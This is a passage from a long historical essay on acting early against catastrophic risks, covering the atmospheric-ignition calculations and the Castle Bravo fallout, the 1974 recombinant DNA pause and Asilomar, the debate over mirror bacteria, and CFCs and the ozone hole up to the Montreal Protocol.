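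Wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame confirmed Compton's estimates of how fast hot air would lose energy, Wiescher reports. But nobody measured how fast nitrogen fusion would release energy until an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began work in 1952. Alexander Zucker, who made the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the government wanted them. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei were less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed.

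The pessimistic assumptions had made measuring the reaction rate less important. If a calculation uses the highest rate that theory allows, a measured rate can only widen the safety margin. The conclusion would be wrong only if the theory was wrong or the physicists had overlooked a more dangerous reaction.

Bethe published a partial check on both in a March 1946 article. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres are at about 20 million degrees, some 20 times hotter than the air around a bomb. If any of those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. Bethe treated this as supplementary evidence because astronomers' figures for temperatures inside stars also came from theory. But the check could reveal a reaction that nobody had thought to calculate, which refining the nitrogen calculation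 could not do.

Later work has left no serious doubt that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a computer study done there. His colleagues assumed that nitrogen nuclei colliding hard enough to overcome their repulsion would react five times as readily as their size implies, and that they would still react readily in far gentler collisions. They started the simulated reaction with a burst of energy equal to 375 million tons of TNT, 25 times the yield of Castle Bravo. The burning stopped in a small fraction of a second and added less than 2.5% to the original energy.

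### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. *Discover* gives the same threshold, but Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

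Bethe rejected the story. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In a 1982 interview quoted in the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". Bethe could speak with authority about the physics, but less so about what Compton, who had died in 1962, had privately decided.

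Compton's number was a probability, and it could not have come from the calculations alone, which give a ratio of energies, expressed as a safety factor of 60. Converting that factor into a probability would have required an estimate of the chance that the calculation was wrong, for which critics of particle colliders later proposed a formula. Neither the 1946 report nor the official history's account of the calculation includes such an estimate. Compton may have had a threshold in mind, but it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that the risk fell just below it.

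About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three chances in a million of killing them all equals nearly 7,000 deaths on average, not counting later generations. In the rule for acting early, the unavoidable share f was 1, because nobody could have prevented any of the harm once the evidence arrived. Waiting for the nitrogen measurements could have delayed the bomb for years during the war. Going ahead was reasonable only if the true chance was far below Compton's figure, and the pessimistic calculation gave the physicists good grounds to think it was. But nobody outside the secret project could check the calculation before the test, and the government kept LA-602 classified until the 1970s.

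### Castle Bravo

Bravo was the first of six tests in the Castle series, held in the Marshall Islands in the central Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 or 7 megatons (million tons of TNT), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium (forms of the element with different masses). The designers had expected only one to add to the explosion, but both did.

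Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours. *The Bravo Accident*, a chapter on the test, counts 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, among those significantly exposed. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of overexposed islanders higher, at about 665. One of the fishermen later died. A National Security Archive article cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout from American tests might account for as much as 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, the estimate was 55%. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. Public anger over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under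 water and in space.

The mistake about lithium explains less of this harm than one might expect. Kunkle and Ristvet found a message sent to the task force eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave both a best estimate and an upper limit for the yield. The designers did not expect the yield to reach the upper limit but said that safety planning should allow for it. The actual yield, 15 megatons, was within that limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had used a still higher limit to decide how far away aircraft should be, which may have saved lives.

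Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that Bravo would have contaminated the same atolls at its predicted yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the yield. The cloud from Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, was 45 miles across after ten minutes, similar to Bravo's. Bravo's larger yield did make the fallout worse.

The more harmful error was in predicting where the fallout would land. For the Castle tests, the task force expected dangerous fallout only within a sector that was 15 miles wide at the test site and extended 500 miles downwind, widening at an angle of 30 degrees. Its rules did not allow the sector to include inhabited islands. The cloud from the Union test grew to three times the sector's starting width in ten minutes.

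Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed an unexpected wind shift, and *The Bravo Accident* repeats this explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet reject it because the important high-altitude winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, within the normal forecast error. They worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they had some reason to defend the testers, but this finding makes the task force look worse because it implies that the safety margin was too small to protect people from an ordinary forecasting error.

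The task force also had safer options. It put four of the six Castle devices on barges, partly because an explosion over deep water throws up less solid debris and so causes less local fallout. It fired Bravo on a reef because the scientists wanted to connect it to extensive instruments on land. At midnight before the test, forecasters downgraded the outlook to unfavourable, and the task force ordered its ships 50 miles further out to sea but left the islanders where they were. Within a few days it had evacuated three atolls, so it could probably have moved the same people before the test, which would have been a small burden compared with the harm they suffered.

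### Best estimates and upper limits

In both cases, the same community of physicists reasoned from nuclear theory to an explosion that nobody had yet seen. They were right that the atmosphere would not ignite and badly wrong about Bravo's yield. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and the calculations had different aims. The predicted yield of 6 or 7 megatons was a best estimate, which can be far off if it leaves out one important reaction. The ignition calculation was meant to overstate the danger, so it could be wrong in many details and still give the right answer.

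Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere did not consider how neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere's carbon. This reaction had no bearing on whether the air would ignite, but its omission shows that capable physicists could overlook a reaction in the gas they were studying.

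Bravo's designers also had an upper limit for the yield, and the actual yield did not exceed it, though it was more than twice their best estimate. Fallout harmed the islanders because the task force had no equally cautious limit for how far and in which direction it would spread.

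## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference, 1971 to the present

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They had to guess how the resulting organisms would behave outside the laboratory, because they had no theory comparable to the one physicists could use to calculate whether burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. In July 1974 some biologists asked their colleagues to stop the experiments that worried them most. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that the work could resume under strict rules. The US government relaxed those rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and the accidents that the biologists had feared never happened.

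### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. They usually insert it into a bacterium on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the bacterium copies whenever it divides. One altered cell can produce billions of copies of a foreign gene overnight. If the gene works in its new host, the bacterium makes the corresponding protein, which is how drug companies came to produce human insulin.

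*Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA* (1972) described one of the first recombinant DNA molecules. At Stanford University, David Jackson, Robert Symons and Paul Berg had joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to genes from the bacterium *E. coli* and from a virus that infects it. Berg, who led the laboratory, planned to put the hybrid into living *E. coli*. Biologists had used the bacterium for decades. It grew easily and rarely made anyone ill, but it also lives in the human intestine, and SV40 causes tumours in laboratory animals.

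In 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course taught by the biologist Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which could settle in the gut, multiply with the viral genes inside them and spread to other people. If the genes then entered gut cells, they might cause cancer. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was. Cancer can take decades to appear, so doctors might have noticed the problem only after the bacteria had spread widely. The unavoidable share f in the rule for acting early would therefore have been close to 1.

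Berg was annoyed and sceptical, but he shelved the experiment after consulting colleagues. Grace (2015) later interviewed him for *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of what the episode could teach people preparing for risks from AI. He told her that with microbes "you can't make a local change", because they can go on reproducing indefinitely.

### The pause of 1974

Only a few laboratories could make recombinant DNA in 1971, so one scientist's restraint had a large effect. By 1973 researchers had found enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences and leave matching loose ends, so they could join pieces from any two organisms. Berg said the work had become simple enough for a high school science class. When Herbert Boyer, a biochemist, described the method at a conference that June, the audience was excited but worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.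 According to slides by the biologist David Baltimore published by NIH (2022), the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg called a few people and formed a committee himself.

The committee's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they could assess the hazards. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The committee asked only for caution over a third kind, which used ordinary animal DNA. It kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The 11 signatories included Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, the last two of whom had developed the new method together, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure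 of DNA.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg told Grace that most of the committee privately thought the experiments carried "little or no risk", though nobody would put the risk at zero. They were asking for a pause because of a small chance of irreversible harm. Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

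Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, sent Berg a counterargument in September 1974. He reasoned that gut bacteria must pick up foreign DNA all the time, so if the resulting hybrids had any advantage over ordinary bacteria, they would already be common. He concluded that a hybrid made in a laboratory should die out in the wild and endanger only the people handling it. Biologists confirmed only later that microbes constantly take up foreign DNA. Even a hybrid that was bound to die out might have infected some people first.

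### The conference and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists, more than 50 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with journalists and a few lawyers. The organisers mixed talks on new research with discussion of the hazards because they thought risks alone would bore biologists. On the last evening, the lawyers described what the courts might do if an organism escaped and hurt someone. Berg recalled that several scientists "blanched" and believed the session changed the outcome.

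The organisers expected to lose a vote on their recommendations and planned not to hold one. One of them, the biologist Sydney Brenner, asked for a vote anyway, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft. Cohen remembered voting against it with Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. He later complained that the meeting had become "a sort of witch hunt" in which people were afraid to disagree, so more people may have opposed the draft than voted against it.

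The conference agreed to match the safety measures for each experiment to its estimated risk. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers judged a few feasible experiments too dangerous to do with any existing measures. They set strict standards at first and called for regular reviews, so that the rules could be relaxed if the hazard proved small.

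The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They bound only laboratories that received its money, but companies generally followed them too. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access, with safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
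| P3 | Lower air pressure inside than outside, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, sealed cabinets and sterilised waste |

They also introduced biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly in the gut. At EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals and people to confirm this. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, disabled genes in *E. coli* so that it needed nutrients he didn't expect it to find in a sewer. Years later the geneticist George Church and his colleagues found that bacteria disabled in this way can live on the missing nutrients that ordinary *E. coli* cells release when they burst.

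### How researchers tested the hazard

In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become a dangerous germ. They concluded that adding a few foreign genes was very unlikely to make it capable of causing an epidemic, because a bacterium needs many traits working together to colonise the gut, cause disease and spread. Few of the molecular biologists at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. The organisers could have consulted more of these specialists in 1975, since much of the relevant knowledge already existed.

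In 1979, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH published a more direct test of whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal, which was essentially what Pollack had feared. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily, so even a rare transfer from the bacteria would show up. They put the complete viral DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection.

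None of the mice that received the living bacteria became infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers purified and injected them, but much less readily than the virus itself. The experiments showed that *E. coli* was very unlikely to be an efficient carrier for a tumour virus. They did not cover toxin genes, other species of bacteria or slower effects of a single cancer gene. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, argued that the NIH's few risk experiments left some central questions unanswered.

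The 1976 guidelines had made the polyoma test harder to carry out by requiring the strictest containment, which few laboratories could provide. Researchers still got an answer within five years of the Berg letter, whereas independent researchers took half a century to measure the damage from leaded petrol.

The NIH began to relax the rules in December 1978. In 1980 it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of containment, and by 1982 it had dropped the prohibitions, though it still required special review for a few kinds of work, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins. In 1995 Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

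### Was the pause worth its cost?

Watson turned against the restrictions soon after signing the Berg letter and came to regard the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake. He complained of "a couple of year delay" in which "I just thought about regulations, not about science." His estimate is roughly right, since 23 months passed between the letter and the NIH guidelines, although the pause itself lasted seven. Tumour virus researchers waited longest, because many had no access to a suitable laboratory until the NIH relaxed its rules in 1979.

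The pause disrupted most other research less because it covered only two kinds of experiment. Human insulin made by bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980. If the restrictions had delayed it by a year or two, diabetics would have lost some benefit, but they could still have used insulin from pigs and cattle. No one has reliably estimated how much the delay held back discoveries or treatments.

Berg's main defence was that scientists earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work. The rules also improved general laboratory safety. Many biochemists who had moved into the field knew little about handling microbes. They sucked liquids into glass pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of live bacteria down the sink, which horrified colleagues who worked with dangerous germs. The guidelines forced them to train, which was useful even though the original fear proved unfounded.

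By 2004 Berg could point to hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This is strong evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work is safe, but it does little to show whether the 1974 decision was wise. The absence of accidents in the early years could have meant either that there was no hazard or that the precautions worked. The later record is more informative, because researchers still had no accidents after the NIH lifted most of the precautions. But it doesn't show that the committee should have known in advance that the work was safe, and it provides little evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which few people have tried.

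A later, related accident shows that the general worry was not absurd. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made mousepox, a mouse virus, far deadlier by adding an immune-system gene to it. Church told Grace that the researchers had expected the change to make the virus milder.

The pause is easy to defend under the rule for acting early. It delayed a few experiments by a few months, and with f close to 1, even a small probability of serious harm could justify that. The strict rules of 1976 to 1979 are harder to defend, because their burden on research grew each year and the chance of an epidemic looked much smaller after the Falmouth meeting. A faster programme of risk experiments would have shortened the period in which researchers had to take precautions they did not need.

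Grace asked how far the organisers had acted on argument alone. They had done so almost entirely. They had few data, and their scenarios depended on bacteriology, virology and epidemiology, in which most of them had little training. But the hazard was immediate, because one laboratory had already made a hybrid molecule and others were ready to follow. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and she found no sign that they had prepared for anything 15 years ahead. Eminent scientists also led the effort, so they did not have to persuade a sceptical profession from outside.

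### What the meeting left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and that ethical questions would have distracted them from the immediate hazard. But one of the conference's working groups wrote that military use might pose the greatest danger of all and urged governments to ban it by treaty. The Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA techniques in its weapons programme, though Baltimore still thinks natural germs would make more promising weapons.

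Critics also objected that the people deciding how much risk the public should bear were those who most wanted the research to continue. According to a participant's account republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), only four non-scientists took part, and their task was to warn the others about the penalties society might impose. Pollack admitted that he might have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but accepted that other people's might not be.

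Many participants wanted to write their own rules before Congress imposed some. They largely succeeded, since no federal law followed. But the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the research and set up a review board composed mostly of non-scientists. When biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers added biological weapons to the programme and invited more people from outside science, in response to long-standing criticisms of the first meeting.

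### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every kind of molecule at once, but chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA.

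In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create such a cell, argued that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics. They reasoned as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins for inspection, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
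2. Bacteria constantly leak into the body through the gut, lungs and small wounds, and the immune system normally kills them. It might fail to kill mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until the host died.
3. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They could therefore spread through soil and water and infect many species of animals and plants.

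Most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues argued that the bacteria would not necessarily starve. They wrote that some nutrients have no handedness, and that ordinary *E. coli* grows well on such nutrients alone. Engineers could also equip a mirror strain to consume ordinary glucose.

Allowing the work under containment, as Asilomar had, did not satisfy them. A laboratory could build a mirror bacterium that needed an artificial nutrient, but others could then remove this safeguard fairly easily. Grace had noted a similar weakness in containment in 2015. If an organism escapes about once a month and new precautions halve the rate, a mild disease becomes half as common, but a germ capable of ending civilisation is delayed by only a month.

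Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that funders refuse to support any attempt to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of proteins needed for a mirror cell. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without mirror bacteria, so a ban on the organisms alone would block little useful research.

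The main dispute is over how early to stop research. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical benefits. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

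This disagreement came up at a September 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One participant suggested drawing the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, because it might lead to a cell that could copy itself. Others pointed out that large technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Participants also disagreed about the hazard itself. They did not know how the immune system would respond to long exposure, or whether mirror bacteria could compete with natural ones for food.

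Researchers can study some of these questions safely by exposing animals or cultured tissue to mirror proteins. But a purified protein does not multiply, so such tests can only partly show what a living mirror bacterium would do. The decisive test would be to make one. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They expect few reliable warning signs before then. If they are right, f is close to 1, as it was for the ignition of the atmosphere, but nobody has calculated a wide safety margin for mirror life.

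So far, scientists have relied mainly on voluntary restraint. Kate Adamala, first author of the 2024 article, gave up her mirror-cell project. In September 2025 she said that nearly everyone who had been interested in building such cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two US federal grants from 2019, worth nearly $4 million together, for designing and building mirror cells.

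Formal rules have come more slowly. The United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear "red lines", according to United Nations University. In 2026 an international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was still drafting policy recommendations. One of the group's four leaders heads a Chinese research institute, which matters because an agreement among Western laboratories alone would not prevent the hazard. A RAND report in August 2026 still found no concerted effort to govern the field, according to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026).

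The biologists of 1974 had to maintain their pause for seven months, until a meeting they had already planned. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years. Scientists would have to maintain a halt for that long and beyond, unless safer experiments gave them good reason to think mirror bacteria would be harmless.

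## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 2026

On 28 June 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were used in spray cans, and nobody had measured any ozone loss from them. The United States banned most CFC sprays four years later based on the calculation, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. By then a large hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica every spring. No model had predicted it, and scientists were still arguing about its cause.

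### How a harmless gas reaches the ozone

Thomas Midgley, who had earlier led the search for the lead additive in petrol, developed CFCs around 1928 as a safer fluid for refrigerators. Manufacturers had been using ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs did not burn and were hardly toxic. Companies later used them in air conditioners, in plastic foam, as solvents for cleaning electronics and, above all, as propellants in spray cans. By 1972 manufacturers worldwide were making about 800,000 tons a year of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12.

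Most of this gas eventually escaped into the air and stayed there. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock and others measured CFCs in the lower atmosphere and found roughly as much as industry had ever produced. Molina and Rowland wanted to know what would remove it. Rain would not remove it, because CFCs barely dissolve in water. They also do not react with the compounds that break down many other pollutants, and sunlight near the ground passes through them without breaking them down.

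That sunlight lacks its most energetic part because of ozone, a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 30 km up, and it blocks almost all ultraviolet light with wavelengths shorter than about 290 nanometres, as Rowland (2006) shows in a later review. But air currents slowly carry CFCs up to heights of 20 to 40 km, where they meet ultraviolet light of around 200 nanometres. This light splits chlorine atoms off the molecules, and two reactions follow:

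1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses that oxygen atom to one of the free oxygen atoms that sunlight continuously produces at those heights. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules, leaving the chlorine atom unchanged and able to react again.

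The cycle stops when chlorine reacts with something else, usually methane, and forms hydrogen chloride. That reaction is at least a thousand times slower than the first step of the cycle, and other reactions later release the chlorine. By a common estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules before it sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

Molina and Rowland judged the size of the effect by comparing chlorine with nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in a similar cycle. Other researchers had calculated that exhaust from a large fleet of supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 6%. If production stayed at its 1972 level, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as the aircraft would have released nitrogen oxide molecules. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does.

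Laboratory measurements supported most steps of this argument, but predicting how much ozone would disappear required a model of the whole stratosphere. Molina and Rowland pointed out that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

### Damage that would outlast the emissions

Molina and Rowland estimated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years. In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production. Even if emissions stayed constant, CFCs would build up until the amount destroyed each year equalled the amount released. The air would then hold 40 to 150 years' worth, or 8 to 30 times the 1974 amount, so most of the effect was still to come.

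The long lifetimes also limited what anyone could do after seeing damage, since there is no practical way to remove CFCs from the air. If all emissions ended the day researchers detected an ozone loss, half of the gas would remain after 28 years at the shortest estimated lifetime and after about a century at the longest. The loss would grow for some years, because CFCs released near the ground take time to reach the ozone layer. Ozone also varies naturally with the season and from year to year, so a loss of a few percent would be hard to recognise at first. All of this raised f, the unavoidable share of the harm.

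### The American aerosol ban

The US National Academy of Sciences published two reports on CFCs and ozone in September 1976. In the first, it forecast that releasing CFCs at 1973 rates would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone, with a possible range of 2% to 20%. In the second, on policy, it said that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary but advised the government to wait for up to two years. It expected new measurements to reduce the uncertainty soon, and the delay to reduce ozone by no more than a fraction of a percent. *The New York Times* reported that the scientists backed curbs on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

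Simple arithmetic supports the Academy's estimate of the harm from delay. Two more years of emissions would add two years' worth of gas to an eventual total of 40 to 150 years' worth, or between 1% and 5%. On a forecast ozone loss of 7%, that is an extra 0.1 to 0.35 of a percentage point. A short wait for a specific set of measurements was therefore defensible even though the gas was so persistent, but a 20-year wait would have added about ten times as much ozone loss.

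In October 1976 the head of the US Food and Drug Administration announced a phase-out of CFC sprays, arguing that their benefit was negligible and the possible harm catastrophic. The final rules followed in March 1978 and took effect in stages from late that year, with exceptions for essential products such as asthma inhalers. Spray cans had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar action, while the European Community asked only for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols and a limit on production capacity.

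The manufacturers mainly objected that the case rested entirely on an untested theory and that nobody had seen ozone decline. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol in 1925. The companies also said that volcanoes and sea spray released far more chlorine than CFCs did. That was true near the ground, but those forms of chlorine dissolve readily in water, and rain removes nearly all of them before they reach the stratosphere. The companies' economic argument was stronger, since many jobs depended on CFCs and a ban in one country would leave its competitors free to keep making them.

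The demand for evidence was also more reasonable than it had been for lead, because independent scientists had the money and instruments to test the theory. In 1975 researchers used balloons to sample the stratosphere and found that CFCs became scarcer with height, as expected if ultraviolet light was destroying them. Others soon detected chlorine monoxide there. So researchers confirmed much of the mechanism long before they could have measured the harm.

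Considering each use of CFCs separately made early action easier. For deodorants and hairsprays, the cost C was small because companies could switch to hydrocarbon propellants such as butane, or to pumps and roll-ons. A modest chance of serious harm was enough to justify that cost. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no equally good alternative, and regulators did not restrict CFCs in them.

### Forecasts that rose and then fell

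The Academy revised its forecast three times in the next eight years. Each figure is the eventual worldwide loss of ozone if CFC emissions stayed near their 1970s level.

| Year of report | Forecast loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | Chemists had found that some chlorine is stored as chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone |
| 1979 | About 16.5% | A new measurement of one reaction implied that more chlorine would be active |
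| 1982 | 5% to 9% | Further measurements implied that less chlorine would be active |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | More revisions in the same direction |

These changes came mostly from laboratory measurements of how fast dozens of chemical reactions occur. A model of the stratosphere combines all these rates, so correcting one could double or halve the result. The 1979 report gave a range of 5% to 28%, and five years later the Academy's best estimate was entirely below that range.

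Pressure for further controls eased as the forecasts fell. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed limits on CFCs in refrigeration, foam and other uses. Manufacturers and their customers formed a lobby group to oppose the limits, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, let the proposal lapse. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes at about the same time, since few customers would buy a more expensive chemical unless they had to. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require cuts.

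This response was defensible given the published numbers. A loss of 2% to 4%, reached over many decades, would cause additional skin cancers but would be far from a catastrophe. The mistake was to treat that range as covering everything that could go wrong. It reflected uncertainty about the reactions in the models but not about reactions the models left out, even though Molina and Rowland had named the most important omission in 1974.

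### The Antarctic ozone hole

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in *Nature* in May 1985. The Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s as part of its general observations. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The October average at Halley had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. More than a third of the springtime ozone over Halley had disappeared, while the newest forecast was for a worldwide loss of 2% to 4% many decades later.

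An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. The satellite data then showed that the depletion extended over the whole continent.

The models had missed it because they lacked chemical reactions on cloud particles. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds, traps air over Antarctica during the winter, as the American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) explains. The trapped air becomes so cold that thin clouds form even in the dry stratosphere. Two stored forms of chlorine, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, hardly react with each other as gases, but they do so quickly on the cloud particles:

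HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms that attack ozone. There are too few free oxygen atoms at that height and season for the 1974 cycle to work well. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules combine, and sunlight breaks up the product and frees the chlorine again. Because this cycle needs two chlorine monoxide molecules to meet, doubling their concentration makes it run about four times as fast. Ozone loss therefore stayed small while chlorine was low, then increased rapidly as it rose.

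The forecast of ozone loss fell in 1976 partly because modellers saw chlorine nitrate as a safe store for chlorine. Over Antarctica, a reaction they had omitted released chlorine from it and made the damage much worse. Unlike the wartime calculation about igniting the air, the ozone forecasts were best estimates and left no margin for an omitted reaction.

### What was known in Montreal

Farman and his colleagues had suggested that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole, but the reactions between gases they relied on could not explain so large a loss. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two other researchers proposed that the clouds were responsible. The two main rival explanations were that intense solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, and that air movements had changed so that ozone-poor air was rising from below, without any chemical destruction.

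Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica later that year. Her team found little nitrogen dioxide, which was strong evidence against the solar explanation, and unusually high levels of active chlorine compounds, which supported the chemical one. But measurements from the ground could not show convincingly that chlorine was destroying ozone in the same air, so a change in air movements remained a possible explanation.

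When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew the Antarctic ozone hole was real and had good but incomplete evidence that chlorine was involved. They had no proof that CFCs caused it, and nobody had firmly established ozone loss elsewhere. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s, and it gave developing countries ten more years.

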